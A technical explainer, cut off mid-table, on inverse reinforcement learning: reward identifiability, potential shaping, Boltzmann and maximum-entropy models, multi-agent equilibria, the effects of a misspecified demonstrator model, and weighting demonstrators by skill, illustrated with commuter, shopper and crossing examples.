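# Inverse reinforcement learning from suboptimal and multi-agent demonstrations, and the solution concepts proposed for it

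## How rewards are inferred from behaviour, and what the standard method assumes

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring what an agent wants from what it does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that earns a high total score. In the inverse problem, an observer, who may be a person or an algorithm, watches a demonstrator act and looks for a reward function that would explain the behaviour. Researchers use this approach when a goal, such as scrambling an egg well, is easier to show than to write down. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a Google Maps project as the largest published application. The project's engineers fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million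 trips and improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

The standard method assumes a single demonstrator who acts optimally. Real demonstrators make mistakes, and many of them act among other agents who respond to what they do. An observer can infer a reward from behaviour only by assuming a behavioural model, which is an account of how rewards produce behaviour. Optimality is the simplest such model, and an observer who drops it has to replace it with another.

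### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process is a model of one agent choosing step by step under uncertainty. It has states $s$, actions $a$, a rule $p(s'|s,a)$ for the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and a reward $r(s,a)$. It also has a discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, which makes a reward that arrives one step later worth $\gamma$ times as much. A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the discounted sum of rewards along the way, and two functions record what an agent can expect of it:

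$$Q^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,V^\pi(s'), \qquad V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a|s)\,Q^\pi(s,a).$$

The value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under policy $\pi$. The Q-function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards. A policy is optimal if no action in any state has a Q-value above the value of that state.

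A commuter can drive from home to the office by two roads. The direct road gives a reward of 2 and ends the trip. The other road gives no reward and leads to a café, and driving from there to the office gives a reward of 2. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.5$, the café route is worth $0 + 0.5 \times 2 = 1$. The Q-values at home are 2 for the direct road and 1 for the café road, so an optimal commuter drives direct. The suboptimality gap is the best achievable expected return minus the commuter's own expected return, so a commuter who goes by the café has a gap of $2 - 1 = 1$.

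The occupancy measure $d^\pi(s,a)$ is how often a policy visits each state-action pair, with a visit at step $t$ weighted by $\gamma^t$. The café route has an occupancy of 1 on the first road and 0.5 on the second. The expected return is the sum of each pair's occupancy times its reward. The return is therefore linear in the reward, which is convenient for an observer who knows the demonstrator's occupancies and wants to solve for the reward.

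### Many rewards fit one optimal policy

Kalman asked in 1964 whether the coefficients of a cost function could be recovered from an optimal controller, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) recount in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, and economists took up versions of the question in the 1970s. Machine learning adopted the formulation in Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), where the task is to find the reward of a Markov decision process given the rest of the process and an optimal demonstrator's policy. A candidate reward passes their test if, in every state, each action the demonstrator takes has a Q-value equal to the state's value and no other action has a higher one.

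Far too many rewards are consistent with the demonstrator's behaviour. A constant reward, for example, makes every policy optimal, so no behaviour could rule it out. Ng and Russell dealt with this by using linear programming to find the reward that separates the demonstrator's policy most sharply from the alternatives. This is a heuristic, as they acknowledged, because behaviour does not show how strong a preference is, and a commuter who barely preferred the direct road would behave exactly like one who hated the café.

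Constant rewards are easy to spot and discard, but potential shaping is harder to remove. It adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$, where $\Phi$ is any function of the state. Along any path, the discounted additions cancel except for the starting state's term, so the values of all plans from a given state shift by the same amount and their ranking does not change. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that potential shaping never changes which policies are optimal and that, apart from positive rescaling, it is the only change with that guarantee when nothing further is known about the environment.

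Give the café a potential of 6 and the other places a potential of 0, and the commuter's reward changes like this:

| Drive | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Home to office, direct | 2 | 2 |
| Home to café | 0 | 3 |
| Café to office | 2 | −4 |

Under the shaped reward, the café route is still worth $3 + 0.5 \times (-4) = 1$. One column describes a driver who is indifferent to reaching the café, and the other describes a driver who loves reaching it and hates leaving. No amount of driving data from this road network can distinguish the two.

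Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, wrote down the whole collection of surviving rewards, the feasible reward set. For an optimal demonstrator with policy $\pi_E$, a reward is feasible exactly when some function $V$ of the state and some non-negative function $\zeta$ satisfy

$$r(s,a) = \underbrace{V(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,V(s')}_{\text{shaping}} \;-\; \underbrace{\zeta(s,a)\,\mathbf{1}[\pi_E(a|s)=0]}_{\text{penalty on actions not taken}}.$$

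The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 for actions the demonstrator never takes and 0 otherwise. For the commuter's original reward, $V$ is 2 at home and 2 at the café, and the penalty on the café road is 1. The shaped reward keeps the penalty and sets $V$ at the café to −4. The observer is free to choose both the shaping term and the penalty. The shaping term can move reward between an action and its consequences, and the penalty can be any non-negative number, because seeing an agent take one action doesn't show how bad the others were. Later papers, including *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025), give a version of the set for demonstrators whose suboptimality lies within a known range.

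Whether the remaining ambiguity matters depends on what the observer wants the reward for. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) formalise this by treating ambiguity as harmless when every reward that fits the data gives the same answer in the intended application. For example, an observer who wants to predict next week's commute can use either column of the table. Identifiability means that unlimited data would determine the reward, except for differences that do not matter for the application.

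A shaped reward can fail when the environment changes, which is also when a reward should be more useful than a copy of the behaviour. Suppose the council reroutes the café road so that it bypasses the café and runs straight to the office. Under the original reward, that road is now worth 0 and the commuter still drives direct. In the shaped column, the café road is worth 3 and the direct road 2, so a planner using those values takes the café road. Shaping would have been safe if the planner had recomputed the potential differences for the new layout, but a reward stored as one number per state and action still reflects the old one. Metelli and colleagues could guarantee transfer only by making the strong assumption that every reward feasible in the old environment is also feasible in the new one. They regarded this assumption as unavoidable in their setting.

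### Demonstrators who choose noisily

The most common replacement for optimality is the Boltzmann-rational model. The agent chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value times a rationality parameter $\beta$:

$$\pi(a|s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q(s,a'))}.$$

At $\beta = 0$ the agent chooses uniformly at random, and as $\beta$ grows, the probability that it chooses the best action approaches 1. For the commuter, the direct road is worth 2 and the café road is worth 1. With $\beta = 1$ the commuter takes the direct road on 73% of mornings and the café road on 27%, and with $\beta = 5$ the split is 99.3% to 0.7%.

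The observer can use the commuter's mistakes to infer how much better one road is, whereas an optimal commuter's choices would show only which road is better. This works because, for a Boltzmann-rational commuter, the logarithm of the odds, here $\log(73/27) \approx 1$, equals $\beta$ times the difference in value. However, the observer cannot separate $\beta$ from the scale of the reward, since doubling one and halving the other leaves every probability unchanged.

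Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, arrived at a similar formula for whole paths. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as miles of motorway or number of hard left turns, and they required the model to reproduce the average feature counts of the demonstrations. Many distributions over paths do so. They chose the one with the greatest entropy, meaning the one that commits to nothing beyond the match. When actions have certain outcomes, that distribution gives a path $\zeta$ with feature counts $f_\zeta$ the probability

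$$P(\zeta\,|\,\theta) = \frac{\exp(\theta^\top f_\zeta)}{Z(\theta)},$$

where $\theta$ holds the weights and $Z(\theta)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Fitting the weights is then a matter of repeated correction. Compute the feature counts that the current weights predict, subtract them from the demonstrated counts, and move the weights in the direction of the difference until it vanishes.

Applying the exponential to paths gives different predictions from applying it to single actions. For example, three equally good paths might connect two places, with two of them sharing their first road. In the action-level model, the driver first picks between two equally good roads, so the separate path gets a probability of 50% and the other two get 25% each. The path-level model gives each path a third. Ziebart and colleagues objected to the action-level model because the best policy under it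 may not be the most probable one.

The path-level model was tested on GPS traces from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, covering more than 100,000 miles on a network of over 300,000 road segments. On held-out trips, its most likely route matched 78.8% of the distance driven, compared with 77.3% for the action-level model and 72.4% for a model that picks the fastest route. Most of the gain over the fastest-route model therefore came from learning preferences at all, and using the path-level noise model instead of the action-level one added only 1.5 percentage points. The path-level model did, however, assign clearly higher probability to the routes the drivers took.

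If the true reward is a weighted sum of the features, feature matching guarantees that a learner who matches the demonstrator's feature counts earns exactly the same reward as the demonstrator, whatever the true weights are. The learner therefore does no better than the demonstrator either, so matching the counts of a mediocre driver produces another mediocre driver.

When actions have uncertain outcomes, the path formula is only an approximation. Later work uses maximum causal entropy, in which the agent maximises its reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices random. This yields the same exponential rule with a "soft" Q-function, where the value of a state is $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_a \exp(\beta Q(s,a))$ instead of the maximum Q-value. For the commuter at $\beta = 1$, the soft value of being at home is 2.31, slightly more than the value of the best road, because it includes the bonus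 for randomness. The Boltzmann-rational agent that Skalse and colleagues define has no such bonus, and it values each action as if it will act optimally afterwards, even though it can make another mistake at the next step.

Cao and colleagues worked out what an observer can recover from an agent of the causal-entropy kind. Given the policy, $\beta$ and the environment, the rewards that fit are exactly

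$$r(s,a) = \tfrac{1}{\beta}\log \pi(a|s) + V(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,V(s')$$

for any function $V$ whatever. Set this beside the feasible set for an optimal demonstrator. The shaping term is still there, untouched. The free penalty has gone, and in its place stands a number the observer can measure, the log-probability of the action. With $n$ states and $k$ actions in each, the reward consists of $nk$ unknowns and the policy supplies $n(k-1)$ independent facts, which leaves one unknown per state.

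A second environment can supply those last $n$ numbers, but more of the same data cannot. Cao and colleagues showed that observing two agents with the same reward and sufficiently different transition rules or discount factors is enough to determine that reward up to an added constant. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives algorithms that choose which environments to show the demonstrator so that few demonstrations are needed.

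All of this depends on the noise having the assumed form, and the formula can be interpreted in more than one way. Rawat and Rust explain that economists derived the same exponential rule from the opposite premise, that the decision maker is fully optimal and the apparent randomness comes from things the decision maker can see and the observer can't. The 27% of mornings at the café could be lapses, or they could be the mornings when the commuter wanted coffee. The choice data would be identical either way, so an engineer who builds a system to correct the lapses is assuming that those visits were mistakes.

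### Several agents at once

A Markov game extends the decision process to $n$ agents. In each state, all of them act, and their joint action $\mathbf{a} = (a^1,\dots,a^n)$ determines the probabilities of the next state and each agent $i$'s own reward, $R^i(s,\mathbf{a})$. Each agent's value therefore depends on everyone's policy.

*Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bergerson, 2021) uses a small example of two drivers who reach a crossing from perpendicular streets. The first number in each cell is driver 1's payoff.

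| | Driver 2 stops | Driver 2 goes |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver 1 stops** | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
| **Driver 1 goes** | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

Driver 1 has no optimal action until driver 2's behaviour is fixed. Going is better if driver 2 stops (5 against 4), but stopping is better if driver 2 goes (1 against 0). Once driver 2's behaviour is fixed, driver 1 faces an ordinary single-agent problem in which driver 2 is part of the environment. A policy that solves this problem is a best response to the others' policies.

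An observer who sees driver 1 stop thus learns little about driver 1's payoffs without some assumption about what driver 1 expected driver 2 to do. Solution concepts supply such assumptions. A solution concept is a rule that says which joint behaviour to expect from given rewards, and it does for a game what optimality does for a single agent. The best known is the Nash equilibrium, in which the agents choose independently and each one's policy is a best response to the rest, so that no agent gains by deviating alone. Formally, for every state $s$, every agent $i$ and every alternative policy $\pi^i$ open to that agent,

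$$V^i_{(\pi^{i,\text{Nash}},\,\pi^{-i,\text{Nash}})}(s) \;\ge\; V^i_{(\pi^i,\,\pi^{-i,\text{Nash}})}(s),$$

where $-i$ stands for everyone except $i$.

The crossing has three Nash equilibria. In the first, driver 1 goes and driver 2 stops; in the second, they swap roles; and in the third, each stops with probability one half. Driver 1's expected payoffs are 5, 1 and 2.5 respectively. By contrast, a single agent's optimal policies all have the same value, so an observer doesn't need to know which one the demonstrator follows. Freihaut and Ramponi (2024), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the loss of this property the first fundamental difference between the single-agent and multi-agent inverse problems. It adds to the ambiguity that constant rewards and shaping already cause.

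### Bergerson's review of the combined problem

Research on suboptimal demonstrators was mostly separate from research on multi-agent demonstrations when Bergerson, at the Stanford Existential Risk Initiative, reviewed the two together in September 2021. Bergerson examined how multi-agent methods cope with demonstrators who are noisy (random variation, like a team playing badly on a rainy day) or biased (systematic variation, like a player who always favours the nearest target), and which solution concepts can accommodate them. The review found that most methods extend the maximum entropy approach to several agents, which handles noise better than specific biases.

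Bergerson judged the Nash equilibrium a poor model of people because it requires each agent to anticipate the others' strategies correctly, it can take an enormous amount of computation to find, and people depart from it in experiments. The review sorts the alternatives into two families. The first relaxes the equilibrium and includes the correlated equilibrium, where agents may coordinate through a shared signal; the logistic stochastic best response equilibrium, where each agent keeps responding noisily to the others; and an entropy-regularised equilibrium for very large populations. The second relies on recursive reasoning or updating. It includes the feedback Nash equilibrium, where agents react to the state of the game as it changes, and a training method called archive multi-agent adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which stores trajectories where agents avoid interfering with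 each other and gradually replaces the original demonstrations with them.

The first family is more coherent than the second. A feedback Nash equilibrium is still a Nash equilibrium and makes no allowance for errors. It is more or less the standard definition in a Markov game whose policies depend on the state. The archive method isn't a solution concept, and because it replaces the demonstrations as it runs, it is doubtful that its final reward describes what the original demonstrators wanted.

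The verdict against Nash was also stronger than the evidence for it. Bergerson reports only one direct comparison, on two grid-world games. The Nash-based method recovered the reward with zero error, the correlated-equilibrium method had an error of about 0.001 or less, and ordinary single-agent inference had an error near 0.3. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from accounting for the interaction between agents. The researchers who ran the test suspected that the lack of noise had made both multi-agent methods look better than they were, and Bergerson called for harder comparisons.

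Bergerson suggested that a relaxed and recursive solution concept might perform well. There was little theory at the time to test the idea against. Three years later, Freihaut and Ramponi still found no earlier characterisation of the feasible reward set for agents in equilibrium.

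## How a wrong model of the demonstrator distorts the inferred reward

An observer can fit a demonstrator's behaviour perfectly and still infer the wrong reward if it uses the wrong model of how the demonstrator chooses actions. This mismatch between the model and how the demonstrator acts is called misspecification. Some misspecification is unavoidable when inferring rewards from people, because nobody has a complete account of how human preferences produce behaviour.

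A hypothetical shopper chooses coffee carefully and insurance carelessly. Two brands of coffee differ in value by 0.25, and the shopper chooses between them with a rationality parameter of $\beta = 4$. Two insurance policies differ in value by 2, but the paperwork is tedious, so the shopper chooses between them with $\beta = 0.5$. The log-odds of picking the better option equal $\beta$ times the value gap, which is 1 in both cases.

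| | Coffee | Insurance |
|---|---|---|
| True value gap | 0.25 | 2 |
| True $\beta$ | 4 | 0.5 |
| How often the shopper picks the better option | 73% | 73% |
| Gap inferred by an observer who assumes $\beta = 1$ | 1 | 1 |

The two inferred gaps are equal for any single $\beta$ the observer assumes, although the true gaps differ eightfold. Observing more purchases won't correct this, because the model already predicts them exactly.

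The observer still knows which coffee and which insurance policy is better, but it can make mistakes when one has to be traded against the other. Suppose a software assistant can take over either two coffee purchases or one insurance purchase, and always picks the better option. The shopper would have chosen wrongly 27% of the time, so each takeover is worth 0.27 times the gap in value between the better and worse option. Using the inferred gaps, the assistant values the two coffees at 0.54 and the insurance at 0.27, so it takes over the coffee purchases. The true values are 0.13 for the coffees and 0.54 for the insurance.

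An observer who suspected this could try to measure the shopper's carelessness separately, say by cutting the price of one option in each shop. A price cut worth 0.25 would shift the log-odds by 1 for coffee and by 0.125 for insurance. But this works only if a pound saved is worth the same to the shopper in both shops, which is another assumption about what the shopper wants.

### Behaviour does not separate the reward from the planner

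Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argued that an observer cannot avoid such assumptions by learning the behavioural model and the reward together from behaviour alone. They describe a demonstrator as a pair consisting of a reward $R$ and a planner $p$ that turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all of the demonstrator's skill and biases. To make the observer's job as easy as possible, they suppose that the observer already knows the demonstrator's policy $\pi$ in every state. The observer then only has to find a pair with $p(R) = \pi$.

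A planner that ignores its input and always outputs $\pi$ is compatible with every reward $R$, so behaviour cannot rule out any reward. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem on corrupted reward signals to show that, whatever policy an assistant follows in trying to serve the demonstrator, some reward leaves it with a suboptimality gap at least half as large as the worst possible one. In a single choice between two actions with rewards between −1 and 1, the worst possible gap is 2, and an assistant that hedges by tossing a coin still risks a gap of 1.

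The usual way out of such a result is Occam's razor, which here means preferring the simplest pair that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs an object. They then construct three pairs that are absurd as explanations but very short. For the commuter of the previous section, who always takes the direct road, the pairs are these:

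- **Indifferent:** the commuter would take the direct road whatever the reward was, and the reward is zero everywhere.
- **Fully rational:** the commuter always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever the commuter in fact does and 0 for anything else.
- **Anti-rational:** the commuter always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever the commuter in fact does and 0 for anything else.

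Each absurd pair consists of the policy plus a few lines of code. Any pair that fits must contain at least the information in the policy, because running its planner on its reward produces the policy. The absurd pairs are therefore within a small constant of the minimum length.

Reversing signs creates a similar problem for a sensible pair of planner and reward. If the commuter's reward is reversed and the planner treats every reward as its negative, the behaviour is the same and the program is barely longer. A preference for simpler programs therefore cannot distinguish a commuter who wants to get to work from one who dreads it and plans against their own preferences. A second environment resolved the remaining ambiguity for Cao and colleagues, but it may not help here because they knew the planner and this observer doesn't.

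Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the absurd pairs have near-minimal complexity in any programming language that can briefly express operations such as negation and taking a maximum. Some such condition is necessary, since one could invent a language in which the correct pair is a single symbol. They conjecture, but do not prove, that the sensible pair is considerably more complex than the absurd ones. Their evidence is that human biases are very detailed. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods, more strongly for chocolate than for wine. A correct planner would have to contain such facts. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, across cultures and even with their own earlier judgements, so picking one decomposition seems to add information that the policy lacks.

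The conjecture is open to a reasonable objection. If people have something like a reward and a planner in their heads, the shortest program for their behaviour may well use both, much as the shortest record of the planets' positions uses the law of gravity. The sensible pair would then be about as short as the absurd ones. But Occam's razor still couldn't pick out the sensible pair, because the sign-flipped pair would be about as short too. The proved part is therefore enough to show that Occam's razor fails, even if the conjecture is false.

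The result still allows inference that starts from more than simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs normative assumptions about which rewards are likely or what counts as a mistake, and that observation cannot supply them. People often agree when they judge one another's motives and lapses, so they must share assumptions of this kind. Boltzmann rationality is a fairly strong example of such an assumption.

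Evidence other than behaviour can also help distinguish between rewards that explain the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice at a poker table with a full house that loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want money and have worked out from the cards that Bob's hand is probably weaker. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and have inferred from his confidence that he has the tens. The same call is therefore consistent with two opposite rewards. If Alice were a program, reading the code would show whether she computes the probability from the cards or from Bob's manner. But the reader would have to trust that the variables mean what their names suggest, and a brain has no variable names. Watching Alice play when she knows Bob's hand would also satisfy most people, though Armstrong and Mindermann point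 out that most people bring normative assumptions to that judgement.

Later work has mostly taken the result as a reason to get the behavioural model from another source. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) concludes that a method must either assume the model or learn it from data, and does the latter by training directly on arbitrarily suboptimal behaviour. Supervised learning needs examples with known rewards, so whoever provides those rewards also supplies the missing assumption. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) considers an evaluator who grades blocks of code and misses a security flaw in one. In one version, the grades fit a wrong reward just as well as the true one. In another, the evaluator still misses the flaw and the observer recovers the correct returns, but only by knowing what the evaluator believes about each block.

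### Which errors leave the reward usable

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out which errors in the observer's behavioural model are harmless when data are unlimited. The demonstrator has a true reward $R^*$ and behaves according to a model $g$, while the observer assumes a model $f$ and infers a reward $R_h$ for which $f(R_h)$ equals the observed policy $g(R^*)$. Skalse and Abate ask whether $R_h$ has the same optimal policies as $R^*$, and whether it ranks all policies in the same order. The ranking matters when the best policy cannot be achieved and a planner has to choose between suboptimal ones.

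| Assumed model | How the demonstrator departs from it | What the inferred reward is sure to get right |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational | A different $\beta$, the same in every state | The ranking of all policies |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any other noise that gives every action some chance and makes the best actions the likeliest | The optimal policies |
| Maximum causal entropy | A different weight on randomness | The ranking of all policies |
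| Optimal | Any departure | Nothing |
| Any of these | A different discount factor or different transition probabilities | Nothing |

The shopper belongs in the second row. In both shops, the shopper is more likely to choose the better option, so the inferred reward has the right optimal policy, which is to buy the better coffee and the better insurance. But it loses the ranking, because the observer thinks that good coffee with bad insurance is as good as bad coffee with good insurance, when the second is better by 1.75.

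The optimality model does worst because the observer assumes that the demonstrator takes all of the best actions and no others. When the demonstrator doesn't, the observer draws the wrong conclusion about which actions are best. This is a reason to use a noisy model, even for an observer who doubts that people's errors look much like Boltzmann noise.

The last row of the table is more worrying, since an observer rarely knows a person's discount factor. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) found that the inferred reward is not guaranteed to be nearly correct, however small the error in the discount factor. In 2022 they had presumed that it would be, and left the question for later.

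In the commuter example, let the observer assume a discount factor of 0.5, and let the café have a potential of 200 instead of the 6 used earlier. The road to the café now has a reward of 100, and the road from the café to the office has a reward of −198. At a discount factor of 0.5, the café route is worth $100 - 99 = 1$, the same as under the original reward, so the two rewards produce identical behaviour. At 0.49, the café route is worth $100 - 97.02 = 2.98$ under the new reward, which beats the 2 available on the direct road, but only 0.98 under the original. An error of 0.01 in the discount factor therefore changes which road is best under the new reward but not under the original. In general, a potential of $x$ shifts the value of the route by $(\gamma_1 - \gamma_2)\,x$, where $\gamma_1$ is the discount factor the observer assumes and $\gamma_2$ is the one used to evaluate the route,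 and the data do not limit $x$.

A wrong transition model causes a similar problem when rewards can depend on where an action leads. Skalse and Abate use the example of a slippery grid, where a step to the right lands straight right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. One reward gives 1 for any of these moves. Another gives −1 for the straight move and 2 for each diagonal. Both rewards reverse these signs for moves to the left. Both average 1 per attempted step to the right and −1 per attempted step to the left, so the demonstrator behaves identically under either. An observer who wrongly believes that the grid isn't slippery would expect the demonstrator to go right under the first reward and left under the second.

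Skalse and Abate measure the error in an inferred reward with a distance called STARC, which removes harmless differences, such as shaping and positive rescaling, before comparing two rewards. The distance is 0 if the rewards rank all policies identically and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. A small distance also limits how much a planner can lose by optimising one reward in place of the other. If the observer assumes the wrong discount factor or transition model, the inferred reward cannot be guaranteed to be within a distance of less than 0.5 from the true one. A constant reward, which ranks all policies equally, is already at distance 0.5 from every reward that ranks some policies above others, so in the worst case the observer does no better than someone who ignores the data.

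Small errors in the observed behaviour can also greatly distort the inferred reward. If any reward and its exact opposite are both scaled close to zero, a noisy demonstrator acts almost at random under either, so a tiny change in the observed frequencies can switch the inferred reward from one to the other. Skalse and Abate prove that this affects every continuous behavioural model, including the Boltzmann-rational one. Requiring the reward to have some minimum size doesn't help, because a reward can be large and consist almost entirely of shaping.

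These are worst-case theorems, so a single bad reward is enough to defeat a guarantee. The commuter's bad reward needs values of 100 and −198 to explain a preference worth 1. If the observer had capped the café's potential at 6, the discount error of 0.01 would have shifted the route's value by only 0.06. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the set of rewards might avoid some of their negative results, provided the true reward stays inside the set. Their longer paper, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), adds that an observer who only wants to imitate the demonstrator can use a false reward if it helps.

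### How large the error is in more ordinary cases

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, also begin with a negative result but reach a more hopeful conclusion. They write the reward in terms of unknown parameters $\theta$ and measure the observer's error by the squared distance between the inferred and true parameters. They measure the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the model predicts the demonstrator's choices perfectly and grows as its predictions get worse.

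When actions are continuous, a model can be arbitrarily close to the demonstrator's behavior in every state and still lead to a huge error in the inferred reward. This can happen when the demonstrator has an exaggerated preference for a tiny range of actions around exactly those that appear in the data. The observer treats these actions as strong evidence about the reward, although they reflect only this preference. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, which is reasonable because the preference has to be tailored to the data set.

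Their positive result bounds the expected error in the reward by the model's average error over the states that the demonstrator visits:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2\big] \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot|s;\theta^*)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot|s;\theta^*)\big)\Big].$$

$\theta^*$ and $\pi^*$ are the true parameters and policy, and $\tilde\theta$ and $\tilde\pi$ are the observer's. The bound needs two conditions. First, only one value of $\theta$ may fit the demonstrator's behaviour best, which excludes the ambiguity that shaping creates. Second, the logarithm of each action's probability must curve downwards as $\theta$ changes, by at least the constant $c$. Roughly, an action that becomes less attractive as $\theta$ rises must not become attractive again at higher values. Hong and colleagues give a counterexample on a three-by-three grid,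 where going up is the best move when $\theta$ is below 4 or above 6 but not in between. The second condition also fails in any state where the choice of action makes no difference, since behaviour there doesn't depend on $\theta$.

The bound can be very loose. For a demonstrator with discount factor $\gamma^*$ and an observer who assumes $\tilde\gamma$, Hong and colleagues show that the divergence is at most

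$$\frac{2\,|\mathcal{A}|\,R_{\max}\,|\tilde\gamma-\gamma^*|}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)},$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions and $R_{\max}$ the largest reward. With five actions, a largest reward of 3 and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, this comes to 500, so the bound on the squared error is $1{,}000/c$. In their own gridworlds $\theta$ lies between 1 and 4, and the squared error could never exceed 9 anyway. The theorem is good evidence that errors shrink as models improve, but it says little about how large they are.

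Hong and colleagues tested how errors in the observer's model of the demonstrator affect the inferred reward. They built three gridworlds, each eight cells by four, with lava to avoid, a nearby waypoint worth 1 and a goal worth 3. The observer had to infer the goal's value. Moves went astray 30% of the time, and the simulated demonstrators either underestimated this risk or discounted the future too heavily. In Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad, the observer had to infer the pad's location. Some of the simulated pilots misjudged the engines' power, and others had not finished training. In both settings, the error in the inferred reward grew less than proportionally with the divergence between the assumed and actual demonstrator, and small divergences never produced large errors.

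Hong and colleagues also collected landings from 10 people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. A policy trained to imitate these people served as the demonstrator. The observer's model of the demonstrator started out near-optimal, and they gradually blended in the human policy. The inferred reward improved steadily. Some improvement was inevitable because the final model was the policy that had generated the data, but it is useful to know that the error didn't jump along the way. This is a mild test, because real models of people don't usually improve by moving in a straight line towards the truth.

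*Human irrationality* (2021), by Chan, Critch and Dragan, compared an observer who knew the demonstrator's type of irrationality with one who always assumed Boltzmann rationality, in randomly generated decision problems and a driving simulation. Using the wrong model harmed reward inference far more than changing from one type of irrationality to another. In one gridworld, a short-sighted demonstrator walks to a reward at the bottom because the reward at the top is too many steps away for it to consider. The Boltzmann observer concludes that the bottom reward can't be much worse than the top one.

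Hong and colleagues and Skalse and Abate mostly consider different sets of rewards, which accounts for their apparent disagreement about whether a nearly correct model is good enough. Every experiment by Hong and colleagues has a single unknown number, which leaves no room for the large offsetting rewards behind the discount theorem. Skalse and Abate fairly object that unique best-fitting rewards are rare in real problems, and that the distance between parameters is a poor guide to whether two rewards favour the same policies. Still, a slightly wrong model is much less of a risk for an observer who can describe the reward with a few well-chosen features than for one who fits a separate parameter to every transition.

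A moderately wrong model of the demonstrator can distort the inferred reward even when there are few parameters to infer. The shopper's case has only two unknown gaps and no shaping. Given the true gaps, a model with the observer's assumed $\beta = 1$ predicts that the shopper picks the better coffee 56% of the time and the better insurance 88% of the time, but the real figure is 73% for both. Errors of 15 to 17 percentage points are not unusual for a model of human choice, and here they were enough to make the assistant pursue the coffee.

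## Weighting and ranking demonstrations by quality

An observer with demonstrations from several people can fit one reward to all of them, but bad demonstrators then make the result worse. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, prove that if everyone supplies the same number of trajectories, the policy from ordinary maximum entropy inference achieves exactly the demonstrators' average return. To do better, the observer has to treat some demonstrations as more informative than others. It can estimate each demonstrator's skill from the data or get a ranking of the demonstrations from another source.

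### Estimating each demonstrator's skill

Beliaev and Pedarsani's method, IRLEED, needs to know only who produced which demonstration. It assumes that everyone is after the same reward, a weighted sum of features with weights $\theta$, and that demonstrator $i$ acts on a distorted version of it with weights $\theta + \epsilon_i$. Each demonstrator also has their own rationality parameter $\beta_i$:

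$$\pi_i(a|s) \propto \exp\big(\beta_i\, Q^{\text{soft}}_{\theta+\epsilon_i}(s,a)\big).$$

The term $\epsilon_i$ represents consistent mistakes, such as overrating a shortcut, and $\beta_i$ represents random slips. When every $\epsilon_i$ is 0 and every $\beta_i$ is 1, the model reduces to ordinary maximum causal entropy.

IRLEED chooses all of these numbers together to make the whole data set as probable as possible. Like ordinary maximum entropy inference, it works by repeated correction, but it computes the difference $g_i$ (demonstrated minus predicted feature counts) separately for each demonstrator. Each round makes three corrections:

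- The shared weights $\theta$ move in the direction $\sum_i \beta_i g_i$, so precise demonstrators pull harder.
- Each $\epsilon_i$ moves in the direction $\beta_i g_i$, which depends on that demonstrator alone.
- Each $\beta_i$ changes in proportion to $(\theta+\epsilon_i)^\top g_i$. It rises if the demonstrator did better than predicted, judged by their own distorted reward, and falls if they did worse.

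The predicted behaviour depends only on the product $\beta_i(\theta+\epsilon_i)$, so different combinations of skill and reward can predict the same behaviour. Suppose three commuters choose between the direct road and the café road, and "bias" is how much each one overrates the direct road.

| | Ana | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mornings on the direct road | 73% | 88% | 27% |
| Log-odds of the direct road | 1 | 2 | −1 |
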